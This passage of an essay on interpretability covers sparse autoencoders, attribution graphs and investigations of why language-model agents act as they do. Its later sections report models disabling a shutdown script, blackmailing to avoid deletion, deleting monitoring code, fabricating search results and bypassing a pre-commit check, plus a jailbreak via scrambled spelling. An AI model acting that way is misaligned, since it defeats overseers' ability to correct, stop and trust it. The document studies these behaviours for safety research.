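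Suppose the model represents only French and law, which often occur together at strengths of 3 and 4. The three-entry dictionary then has a spare entry, and it can lower its penalty by learning $(0.6, 0.8)$ as a single "French law" latent, though the model has no such feature. Other researchers have seen this happen in toy models, so McDougall and colleagues list it as an open question for real ones. *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice* (2025) argues more generally that if sparsity were the right assumption, a larger dictionary should recover more of the true features until it had them all. But larger dictionaries also split off special cases and learn combinations.

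The labels can also be unreliable. Sharkey and colleagues describe a study of BERT, an older language model, in which people gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. People can also find plausible meanings for arbitrary directions. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, a blog post by a researcher who writes as agarriga, describes a more troubling 2025 result by Heap and colleagues, in which autoencoders with automated labels seemed to work about as well on networks with random weights as on trained ones. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a good labeling score alone doesn't show that a latent corresponds to something the model learned. agarriga blames the automated labeling more than the autoencoders and expects the labeling to improve as language models get better at writing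 specific descriptions.

### A score that was easy to improve

Even the reconstruction scores are hard to interpret. *HobbyLM* reports that its dictionary captures 97.5 to 98.4 percent of the variance in the activations with 32 latents active. agarriga puts the usual figure at about 80 percent. Neither figure measures how much the missing variance matters to the model. When Gao and colleagues substituted their dictionary's reconstructions for GPT-4's real activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Sharkey and colleagues note that the errors are partly predictable from the activations, which suggests that dictionaries systematically leave out some kinds of structure.

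Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping that they would make any activation interpretable. The team later judged that it would have learned much faster if it had measured progress on tasks instead of on the tradeoff between reconstruction and sparsity. New designs reduced the reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but perfect reconstruction was unrealistic, and nobody could say what a somewhat smaller error allowed a researcher to do.

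Results on tasks were clearer. The team had predicted that a probe built from a few latents would hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. Dictionaries also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. They were better at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as representations of whether the model can recall facts about a given person or thing. The team concluded that dictionaries are good for open-ended discovery, but that researchers who already know what they want to study usually do better to build a dataset for it.

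An investigator explaining a particular action knows what the action was and can build a dataset of similar cases, but the reason for it may be one that nobody would have thought to list. So the judgment against dictionaries as a general tool does not settle whether they are useful for explaining decisions.

According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team then gave fundamental autoencoder research a lower priority but still released the Gemma 3 dictionaries in December 2025. McDougall and colleagues write that they are now less interested in new kinds of autoencoder than in using existing ones to debug strange behavior. Other researchers have built task-based tests, including SAEBench for dictionaries and MIB for methods that find circuits.

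agarriga considers the wider loss of enthusiasm an overcorrection and argues that full understanding of a language model is impossible without finding its concepts. But agarriga also says that autoencoders were no help in their own research. The argument is about what better dictionaries might do, and the team's complaint was that the usual scores could not tell anyone whether the dictionaries were getting there.

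### The same steps for a decision

Suppose an investigator tries to study decisions the same way, starting with a thousand transcripts from a coding agent. Some of the transcripts contain a decision such as editing a failing test.

The first difficulty is finding the decisions. Every token yields an activation, so a transcript of 20,000 tokens gives an autoencoder 20,000 training examples. The same transcript may contain only one decision worth explaining, and a person has to find it or write a definition that software can apply. Some decisions leave nothing to search for, such as an agent's decision to carry on when it could have asked the user a question.

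A transcript also omits what the agent might have done instead. Software can't reliably recover these alternatives from the model's next-token probabilities, because the second most likely token often begins the same action in different words. When an agent is about to write "I'll edit the test", for example, the second most likely token may be "Let", which would begin "Let me edit the test". An investigator cares about different actions the agent could have taken, such as repairing the function or reporting that it was stuck, and the agent could have worded each of them in thousands of ways. Wang and colleagues did not have this problem because their sentences offered a choice between two names.

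Then the investigator has to choose a span of text. An autoencoder takes an input of fixed size, usually one layer's vector at one position, but a decision has no fixed size. The command that edits the test may be thirty tokens long, and the agent may have settled on it hundreds of tokens earlier. If the span starts too late, it covers only the agent carrying out the decision. If it starts at the beginning of the transcript, it includes everything the agent read, most of it unrelated to the test.

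The loss is the hardest part to replace. An autoencoder tries to reproduce $h$, and $h$ is sitting in memory, exact and free. There is no record of an agent's true reason to compare an explanation with. The closest substitute is probably to score an explanation by its predictions. Make $n$ changes to the prompt, the environment or the activations. For change $i$, let $p_i$ be how often the agent still edits the test, and let $\hat p_i$ be how often it should do so according to the explanation. The error is then

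$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - \hat p_i)^2$$

This resembles a standard that Sharkey and colleagues propose for interpretability in general, that a good explanation should predict what happens under interventions. It would be a real score, but a much less convenient one than reconstruction error:

- It depends on which changes someone chose to make. An explanation can do well on ten changes to the prompt and fail on the eleventh.
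- Each $p_i$ takes many runs to measure. Estimating a rate near 50 percent to within 5 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 385 runs, and for an agent each run may be a long session of work.
- A long enough list of special cases would predict everything. Autoencoders have a sparsity penalty to prevent this kind of cheating, but there is no agreed way to measure how complicated an explanation in words is.
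- Training can't improve a written explanation by making tiny adjustments to it, as it does with the numbers in an autoencoder.

An explanation such as "The agent edits tests when the deadline is close" might predict the agent's behavior with very low error, yet identify none of the computation inside the model that leads to it.

Pooling cases is also a problem for decisions. Researchers work out what a latent means by comparing the many passages where it is active, but similar actions can have different causes. Take the toy agent, which acts without asking first when the user is in a hurry or the action can be undone. Suppose it did this 100 times, 50 times with only the hurry and 50 times with only an action that could be undone. Removing the hurry would have made it ask in 50 of the 100 cases. On average, the hurry accounts for half of the decision, but in any single case it accounts for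 all of it or none of it.

Real circuits show something similar. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Miller and colleagues that a circuit's performance varies widely between examples of the same task. A circuit can therefore approximate a model's average behavior on a task well but its behavior on individual examples poorly.

A language model could easily write labels for decisions, but checking them would be harder. Software can compute how strongly a latent activates on a new passage and compare that with the strength predicted from its label, but it can't compute whether an agent edited two tests for the same reason. Steering doesn't solve this problem, because a latent that can make a model refuse may not have caused a refusal that happened without steering.

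Despite these difficulties, an investigator can still explain a decision by choosing the case, the alternative and the span, and running counterfactual tests. But each choice affects the result, so two teams that choose differently cannot compare their scores, and nobody can process a million decisions overnight. That is a good reason why work on features grew faster. It is a weaker reason to expect more from features than it seemed in 2023, because decisions mainly lacked a score like reconstruction error, and that score turned out to be a poor guide to what dictionaries could do.

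### Circuit discovery, the nearest equivalent

The method Wang and colleagues used to study the choice between two names has since become a procedure called circuit discovery. As Sharkey and colleagues describe it, researchers choose a task and a dataset, divide the network into parts, intervene to find which parts matter for the task, work out what each one does, and test whether the resulting circuit behaves like the whole network.

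A method called ACDC automates one step of circuit discovery, the search for the parts of the model that matter. Researchers still rely on intuition and custom experiments to choose the task and explain what the parts do. Sharkey and colleagues think that even fully automating the current procedure would not give satisfactory explanations of a model's behavior. Existing measures of a circuit's faithfulness also depend on how the researcher carries out the interventions, so circuit discovery does not have one dependable score either.

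Dictionaries can supply latents as the parts of a circuit. Such a circuit is easier to read than one made of neurons, but there are many more parts to test. If 100 latents are active at each position, a prompt of 1,000 tokens in a model with 50 layers has five million active latents, and testing them one at a time would take five million runs. Attribution patching avoids this by using gradients, which indicate how the output would respond to a very small change in each latent, and extrapolating to larger changes. Nobody is sure how good this approximation is. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) also treats interventions as requiring too much computation for dictionaries, and uses sparse regression, a statistical method for explaining each quantity with only a few others.

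Researchers also add an error node to account for what the dictionary misses. It holds the difference between the real activation and its reconstruction, so the circuit still accounts for the full activation. If the error node matters a lot, the latents have not captured the computation. As agarriga points out, researchers can therefore tell when to trust a circuit built from an imperfect dictionary. However, the error node does not show them what the missing part contains.

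Attribution graphs come closer than most circuits to explaining one decision because they trace a single prompt. Systems for automated counterfactual investigation, such as CHIVE, start from the behavior and test possible reasons for it. Deng and colleagues suggest another combination of methods for models that reason at length before they act. Researchers would rerun parts of the model's reasoning many times, see which steps change the outcome, and use the dictionary to find which latents appear in the different branches.

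## Building up from features to a decision with attribution graphs

Once researchers have the features, they can trace how those features led to a particular choice. This is a good reply to the charge that people who favor starting with features have neglected decisions. Anthropic's interpretability team published a method for tracing features in this way in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

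The method produces an attribution graph, which maps how features influenced each other and the output for one prompt and one output token. Earlier tools for automated circuit discovery worked on a whole task. ACDC, for example, runs a model on many prompts for the same task, cuts the connections between the model's components one at a time, and discards every connection whose removal barely changes the output. The remaining circuit describes how the model usually handles the task, not how it produced a particular output. The parts of an attribution graph also have labels such as "Texas" instead of attention head numbers.

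### Building a substitute that is easier to trace

MLPs are hard to trace through because their neurons mix concepts and respond nonlinearly to their inputs. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a substitute for them. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reproducing a single activation. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

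$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ lists the strengths of that layer's features, and $\hat y^\ell$ is the predicted output of its MLP. As with a sparse autoencoder, the training loss combines squared error with a sparsity penalty. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

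Swapping the transcoder in for all the MLPs gives a "replacement model". In a small 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50 percent of prompts, excluding easy prompts where the original was at least 80 percent confident. A replacement that differs this often can't explain the original's choices, so Ameisen and colleagues adjust it for each prompt they study. They add back the exact difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. They also hold fixed the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token position takes from every other, and the scaling factors it uses to normalize its activations.

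The adjusted model gives exactly the same output as the original, but this is not evidence that the explanation is right. Adding back the difference would make the outputs match with any transcoder, however bad.

The adjustments also make the influence of one feature on another linear, so that doubling the strength of the first doubles its contribution to the second. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

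$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},\,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},\,t}^{\ell_t}$$

The formula starts with $a_s$, the strength of the source feature. The decoder vector $W_{\text{dec},\,s}$ is what that feature writes at layer $\ell$. The matrix $J$ carries this through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads to the target's layer and token position, without passing through any MLP. The encoder vector $W_{\text{enc},\,t}$ then measures how closely the result matches what the target responds to. The edges into $t$ add up to its total input, and $t$ is active if that total exceeds its threshold.

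Besides features, a graph contains nodes for the prompt's tokens, the most likely output tokens, and errors. An error node represents the part of an MLP's output, at one layer and position, that the transcoder failed to predict. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a researcher cannot trace what caused it.

A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues prune it to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, which typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the behavior explained by about 20 percent. Researchers then group features with similar roles by hand. In a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", for instance, three features respond to "digital" in different contexts, but all that matters for the acronym is that the word begins with D.

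Because the graph describes the substitute model, it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, researchers strengthen or suppress groups of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and replaced the model's "Texas" features with "California" features, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

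### Answering or declining

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses between answering a question and declining to answer. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays, the model apologized and said it could find no record of him. When they asked the same question about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball".

The graph for the Batkin question starts from the first token of the apology, "I". Features related to sports push the model toward naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushes harder toward apologizing. The "can't answer" features get much of their input from features that are active in almost any conversation with a user, which suggests that the model declines by default. They also get input from a group of "unknown name" features. The graph for the Jordan question starts from the "can't answer" features and has negative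 edges to them from features related to Michael Jordan and from a group of "known answer" features.

In an example with invented numbers, a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 2 and receives 6 from the conversation features, 3 from an unfamiliar name and −8 from "known answer" features. Batkin's name is unfamiliar, so the total is 6 + 3 = 9, which is above the threshold, and the model declines. For Jordan the total is 6 − 8 = −2, so the feature is inactive and does not suppress the sports features. This explanation is contrastive because it explains why the model answers instead of declining.

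*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports interventions on each of the three groups. The steering factors in the table are multiples of a group's ordinary strength, and a negative factor reverses the group's effect.

| Question about | Intervention | Most likely first tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | none | start of apology 99.7% |
| Batkin | "known answer" at 5× | Chess 51%, start of apology 9% |
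| Batkin | "can't answer" at −10× | Chess 39% |
| Batkin | "unknown name" at −20× | Chess 88%, start of apology 1% |
| Jordan | none | Basketball 99.9% |
| Jordan | "can't answer" at 20× | start of apology 54%, Basketball 34% |
| Jordan | "unknown name" at 20× | Basketball 99% |

Most of these results fit the graph. Strengthening the "known answer" features made the model name a sport for a man who does not exist. But the last row contradicts the graph, which predicted that strengthening the "unknown name" features would make the model decline to answer. The researchers could not get it to do so before the steering broke the model.

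The steering factors are also large, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism. Strong steering can have side effects too. *Entity Recognition Feature Steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post that follows up this work in a small open model, reports that steering Arabic-language features at three times their normal strength or more produced words in German, Spanish, Polish and Dutch. The experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore show that these features can switch the model between answering and declining, but they are weaker evidence that the features determined which it did at their ordinary strength.

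The same circuit may explain a real mistake. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Some "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, even though the model did not know the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper. This finding is useful for investigating why the model invented an answer instead of admitting ignorance, and a list of active features alone would not have provided it.

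An ordinary graph of the Jordan question would not have provided it either. Such a graph leaves out inactive features, and the "can't answer" features were at only 10 percent of their level in the Batkin question. According to *Circuit Tracing*, a graph also includes only enough output tokens to cover 95 percent of the probability. "Basketball" had 99.9 percent, so the apology would not have appeared as an alternative. Lindsey and colleagues found the circuit by comparing two prompts chosen to differ in whether the person was known. They chose the decision and the alternative first, then used features to explain the decision.

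### Planning a rhyme

A rhyming poem provides a better example of a discovery that nobody had to suspect in advance. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. The researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

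Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model write a line ending in "habit". When the researchers inserted features for a chosen word in 25 other poems, the model ended the line with that word 70 percent of the time. In the rabbit poem, steering had an effect only at the line break. The "rabbit" features also influenced the words before the planned word, helping to produce "like", which set up the comparison.

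This supports the argument that an unsupervised method can find reasons missing from an investigator's list. It also shows that a graph can connect a choice to an earlier point in the text, at least over a few words. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either the model plans only some of the time, or the transcoder lacks features for some planned words.

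### How much of the computation a graph covers

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and they say that even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The examples show that the method can explain a choice, but at that success rate it probably won't explain any given one.

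One reason is that the transcoders are incomplete. The largest had a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent for the 18-layer model and 21.7 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Error nodes can account for a larger share of an answer, because errors at many layers add up. In one example graph from the 18-layer model, about 61 percent of the influence on the output came from the prompt and 39 percent from error nodes. When Ameisen and colleagues tried a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, the model refused, but they could not trace why because nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error node.

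Even a transcoder with no error could work differently from the model it imitates. The cross-layer design produces shorter paths, which are easier to read. They average 2.3 steps from the prompt to the output, compared with 3.7 when each layer has its own transcoder. But for the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to" in the 18-layer model, the single-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, while the cross-layer transcoder compressed this into features at the first layer. If the original model does build up its answer gradually, the simpler graph misrepresents how it does so. The sparsity penalty may encourage this, because one feature that writes to many layers can incur a smaller penalty than a chain of separate features.

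Ameisen and colleagues measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions. They ranked pairs of features by how much one influenced the other in the graph, and again by how much the second changed when they removed the first from the model. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. They also made the same changes in the adjusted substitute and in the original model. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A researcher can therefore trust a link between neighboring layers more than a chain of links from the prompt to the answer.

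Mislabeled features are another source of error. When researchers ran every possible two-digit addition problem to see exactly when each feature was active, they found that they had mislabeled some features from example passages alone. They had mistaken a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 for one that represents sums ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues expect the problem to be much worse for the many slightly different features involved in refusing a request, where nobody can list all the cases. An investigator who confuses "this request is dangerous" with "this request mentions danger" will give the wrong reason for a refusal.

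### Attention and the information that reaches a choice

Fixing the attention patterns makes the arithmetic simple, but a graph can then show what information moved between two positions without showing why, which is sometimes all a researcher wants to know. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because it attended to option B, but not how it had identified 1945 as correct.

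The same gap appeared in a case of bad reasoning. A user asked for help with a calculation and said they had already got 4. The last step was to multiply by 5, so the model worked backward from 4 and claimed that the previous step came to 0.8. Lindsey and colleagues could trace the 0.8 to the user's suggestion, but they could not say why the model attended to that suggestion, which is what someone worried about flattery or cheating would most want to know.

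Fixing attention can reverse the apparent result of an intervention. In one experiment in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a disguised request led the model to begin giving dangerous instructions, and it refused only after finishing a sentence. The researchers then turned off features that mark the start of a new sentence. With attention fixed, the model refused immediately, but when attention could respond to the change, the model kept complying. From the first result alone, a researcher would have concluded that these features only delayed the refusal, when in the working model the refusal depended on them.

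Ameisen and colleagues suggested a remedy. An attention head computes a score for each pair of positions, and the score depends on the activations at both. If $x_i$ is the activation at the position doing the attending and $x_j$ is the activation at the position it attends to, the score is, apart from a scaling constant,

$$x_i^{T} W_{QK}\, x_j$$

where $W_{QK}$ is a learned matrix. Writing each activation as a sum of features turns the score into a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. In the question about the war, for example, a feature for "looking for the right answer" at the end of the prompt might pair with a "correct answer" feature on option B and raise the score. The difficulty is the number of pairs. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 for every two positions, and a model has many heads.

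Four months later, many of the same researchers published a method along these lines. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds the results to attribution graphs. This addresses the most serious gap in the original method, since researchers no longer have to take the attention patterns as given. But the method still relies on a dictionary of features, so missing or mislabeled features remain a problem, and it adds material to graphs that were already hard to read.

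### The work of reading graphs

Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained researcher can sometimes spot the key mechanism in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, not counting the experiments to check it. Anthropic puts the time at a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. That is fast for a scientist who would otherwise need a new research project for each question, but far too slow for a company that wants to know why its agents took thousands of actions.

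More people can now make attribution graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a free library that produces them for popular open models, and a website hosted by Neuronpedia for exploring them. The library also lets users set features to chosen values and see how the output changes. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode then collaborated on replications and extensions, which Neuronpedia published. Being able to trace open models removed a serious obstacle to checking the original claims, because outsiders cannot inspect the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Users still need a trained transcoder for the model they want to study.

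*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* proposes a way to interpret attribution graphs automatically and tests it on short factual prompts in Gemma 2 2B, a model with about two billion parameters. The paper does not claim that the method will work on long reasoning without changes, and the method does not yet account for attention. Automation would save the most time on long and complicated graphs, which are also the hardest to interpret correctly.

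### From one token to a long task

The answer-or-decline case suits the method because the first token nearly determines the decision. A response that begins with "I" is almost certainly an apology, so explaining that token explains most of the decision. Many decisions have no such token, and Lindsey and colleagues list reasoning that doesn't come down to a single crucial token among the cases where their method gives no insight. They had also not scaled the method to prompts longer than about a hundred tokens, while an agent's transcript might run to 20,000.

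A faster computer would help with the length, but researchers would still have to choose which token to explain. Suppose an agent writes "I'll delete the old file" in its chain of thought and issues the command a thousand tokens later. A graph for the word "delete" in the command would probably lead back to "delete" in the plan. When a model copies an earlier word, the original graphs show little more than an edge from that word to the output. Tracing attention could explain how the model found the word to copy, but neither method would explain why the agent planned to delete the file instead of asking first.

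That would require a graph for the plan, or for whatever came before it. The plan may have followed from an error message, a misread instruction and several earlier remarks, each of which would need its own graph. At one hour per graph, tracing all 2,000 tokens of a piece of reasoning would take 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. Tracing only a few tokens is feasible, but the investigator first has to find the points where the agent could still have chosen differently.

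## The case for starting with the decision

Researchers who start from the decision first ask what someone needs to know about the model's action, then choose what to trace. Usually that person needs to know why the model acted, because the right response depends on the reason.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post arguing for more research of this kind, imagines a company that catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was trying to make the system faster and didn't realize what the code was for, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If the model was deliberately escaping oversight, it will get around the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive protection. The post uses the term "model forensics" for the investigation that would distinguish these cases. It counts a harmful action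 as misalignment if the model knew it was going against the user's intent, and as a mistake if the model didn't realize it was causing harm.

A list of active features might not distinguish the two cases. A "monitoring code" feature could be active in both, since the model has to read the file before deleting it.

The post lists ten cases of alarming behavior with less alarming explanations. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results when the real ones contained fake, defamatory content about Anthropic. It mistook that content for a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, which it had been trained to ignore. In another, Hopman and colleagues studied models that blackmail people who threaten to delete them. Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86 percent to 18 percent when the prompt no longer included an instruction to consider what its situation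 meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) likewise warns that an agent may delete important material because of conflicting instructions or a misunderstanding.

These cases show that a bad action is weak evidence of a bad motive. They don't show how often the motive is bad, because they were chosen to make the post's point. Some of the explanations are also not very reassuring. For example, Anthropic attributed overly aggressive actions by Claude Mythos Preview to a drive to finish the user's task that outweighed the risks, and a company would still want to fix that.

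Starting with the question also narrows the search. To tell a confused model from a subversive one, an investigator needs to know whether the model recognized the code as oversight and whether that led to the deletion, and can ignore most of the model's other features. The risk, which worried Olah, is that the investigator will look for the wrong features and find support for them anyway. Supporters of the top-down approach rely on experiments to catch such errors, and they report that simple experiments are often enough.

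### From concepts to tasks

In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues proposed representation engineering, an early version of the top-down approach. They took from cognitive neuroscience the idea that patterns spread across many neurons are a better starting point than single neurons and their connections. A researcher picks a concept such as honesty, runs the model on prompts that ask it to be honest or dishonest, and finds a direction that separates the two sets of activations. The researcher can then use that direction to monitor or steer the model, without a dictionary of features. But this method starts from a concept that a person chose rather than an action that needs explaining, so Olah's dog-head example applies directly.

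Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team went further in December 2025, announcing that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would instead work on specific problems in making advanced AI safe. It calls this approach pragmatic interpretability. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the next day, Nanda cites the team's frustrating first half of 2024, when it was trying to improve sparse autoencoder scores. He also cites Anthropic's success in using a simple steering vector to make a model stop recognizing tests.

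Under the new approach, each project has a distant goal, such as being able to show that a model is scheming, and a proxy task, which is a test on today's models that tracks progress toward the goal. The proxy task can be as simple as predicting the effect of a particular intervention and checking the prediction. A bad proxy can still mislead researchers. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark of such models but miss strategic deception.

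The team also recommends spending a few days on the simplest methods, such as prompting, reading the chain of thought, steering and probes, before building anything complicated. It says that interpretability researchers, itself included, are biased toward intellectually satisfying techniques. What counts as simple depends on what is already available. The team considers an attribution graph a standard tool for someone who already has trained transcoders.

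This changes what the field studies as well as how. The team now also explains a model's behavior without looking at its activations, and it agrees that this is not mechanistic interpretability in the usual sense. So some of the recent growth in research on decisions comes from work that doesn't study model internals.

### From a suspicious action to a tested reason

*Model Incrimination*, which investigates concerning behavior in six test environments for agents, uses a protocol with two steps: getting hypotheses from the chain of thought, and testing them mainly by changing the environment. In more detail, an investigator would:

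1. Read the chain of thought from many runs to learn how the model understood its situation.
2. Write down rival reasons for the action, including innocent ones.
3. Work out what each reason predicts about a situation the model has not yet faced.
4. Edit the prompt or the files to create that situation, changing as little else as possible.
5. Run the model many times and measure how often it still takes the action.

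The third step does most of the work, because a result is informative only if the rival reasons predict different things. Let $M$ be the hypothesis that the model was misaligned, $C$ that it was confused, and $E$ the result of an experiment. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(M \mid E)}{P(C \mid E)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(C)} \times \frac{P(E \mid M)}{P(E \mid C)}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investigator starts with odds of 1 to 20 that a model was misaligned. Three experiments each give a result that is four times as likely if the model was misaligned than if it wasn't. If the experiments are independent, the odds rise to 64 to 20, a probability of about 76 percent. But if one flaw produced all three results, such as an ambiguous phrase in every prompt, the second and third add no evidence, and the probability is only about 17 percent. This is why *Model Incrimination*, which has no record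 of the model's true reasons to check against, looks for agreement between independent experiments.

Editing the environment is easy but hard to do well, because an edit may remove only part of its target or accidentally change something else. Removing one reason may also leave the decision unchanged because another reason is enough to produce it, as with the toy agent that acted if either of two features was active.

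In one investigation in *Why did my model do that*, researchers in the MATS program asked Kimi K2.5, an open model from China's Moonshot AI, to improve a company's email seeking investment. In the company's files, the model found a legal review showing that the company's main client used its product to surveil an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65 percent of runs, the model mentioned this in the email to investors.

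Removing the ethically troubling content cut the rate to 35 percent. Removing the legal concerns or the risk to investors had a much smaller effect, around 10 percentage points each. The rate fell to about 3 percent only when the researchers removed several of these together. When they varied the recipient, the model disclosed the surveillance in 88 percent of runs to the board, 23 percent to a regulator and 11 percent to landlords. A purely ethical motive would not explain such a gap between the board and the regulator, so the recipient's financial stake probably mattered too. The model's own justifications would have been a poor guide, because it endorsed many motives at once and the one it cited most did not have the largest effect.

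For long transcripts, *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests rerunning the model from different points to find which turns matter. If an agent takes 1,000 turns and its choice becomes settled at a single point, an investigator can find that point in about ten rounds of reruns by halving the remaining stretch each time. This is far less work than drawing a graph for every token, but it doesn't explain why the choice became settled there.

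### Gemini and the shutdown script

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated models that appeared to resist being shut down. The model works through math problems on a computer, using a command to fetch each new one. Before it has finished, it learns that fetching the next problem will trigger a shutdown. It can see and disable the script that will carry out the shutdown. Models sometimes disabled the script, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown.

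Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down before it had finished a set of problems. Methods that use internals took a lot of resources to apply to the model, so the researchers began by reading its chain of thought. The reasoning there suggested that Gemini had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to let itself be shut down, and sometimes put the problems first. If so, telling it which instruction took priority should end the resistance. The clarification should make much less difference if Gemini was protecting itself, which was the more obvious explanation. The researchers added a statement that allowing the shutdown took absolute priority, and Gemini complied every time.

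The researchers stopped there because they had their answer. The result is strong evidence against a drive to survive that overrides clear instructions, but weaker evidence against a mild preference for staying on, which might affect the model's choice only when instructions conflict. Researchers could test for that preference by giving the model the same kind of conflict with no shutdown involved. If the model put the math problems first just as often, self-preservation wouldn't be needed to explain its choice.

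The explanation also may not hold for other models. Palisade, an AI safety research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clarified instruction. The DeepMind team could not examine those models, but guessed that a model specialized for coding may be drawn to anything that looks like a coding puzzle, including a script it could disable.

### Kimi and the blocked commit

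*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a case in which confusion did not explain the behavior of Kimi K2 Thinking, another Moonshot model. The researchers asked the model to improve type checking in a software library. Type checking automatically searches for places where code uses the wrong kind of data. The model had to set up a check that runs before every commit (a saved change to the code), add a small marker file and commit that file. But the library already contained many type errors, so the new check blocked the commit.

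Kimi could either fix all the errors or violate its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13 percent of runs. Its chain of thought often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, and sometimes arguments that its own approach was more proper than the user's.

The researchers tested three possible reasons or beliefs, each with its own prediction:

| Hypothesis | Prediction | Result |
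|---|---|---|
| Kimi wanted to avoid the work | Fewer errors lead to fewer workarounds | The rate fell smoothly as the number of errors fell |
| Kimi thought it was not supposed to fix the errors | Asked about the situation in the third person, it sometimes advises against fixing them | It never did |
| Kimi knew the developer would disapprove | After a workaround, it more often picks a narrow review that would miss it | The researchers never saw this |

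The first result is consistent with laziness, but also with a model that considers a dozen repairs part of the job and a thousand repairs beyond it. The second test was meant to rule out that misunderstanding. But Kimi's answers in the third person may not reveal what it believed during the task. In a different experiment in *Why did my model do that*, Kimi K2 Thinking had read a file containing a secret number. When researchers asked in the same conversation whether this was legitimate, it said yes 80 percent of the time. When they described the situation in the third person, it never said yes.

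The third result is an absence of evidence, and the researchers treat it cautiously. Kimi may have realized it was being tested, misunderstood the choice between reviews, or been willing to cut corners but not to hide it. Even if an event never occurs in $n$ independent runs, the 95 percent upper limit on its rate is still roughly $3/n$. Lowering that limit to 3 percent would require about 100 runs with a workaround, or about 770 runs in total, since workarounds occur in 13 percent of runs.

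They concluded that the laziness was real, that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, and that they could easily be wrong. The more important question, whether Kimi was misaligned, is therefore still open. Kimi's remark that its approach was more proper suggests that it knew it was departing from the instructions, but not necessarily that it expected the user to object.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

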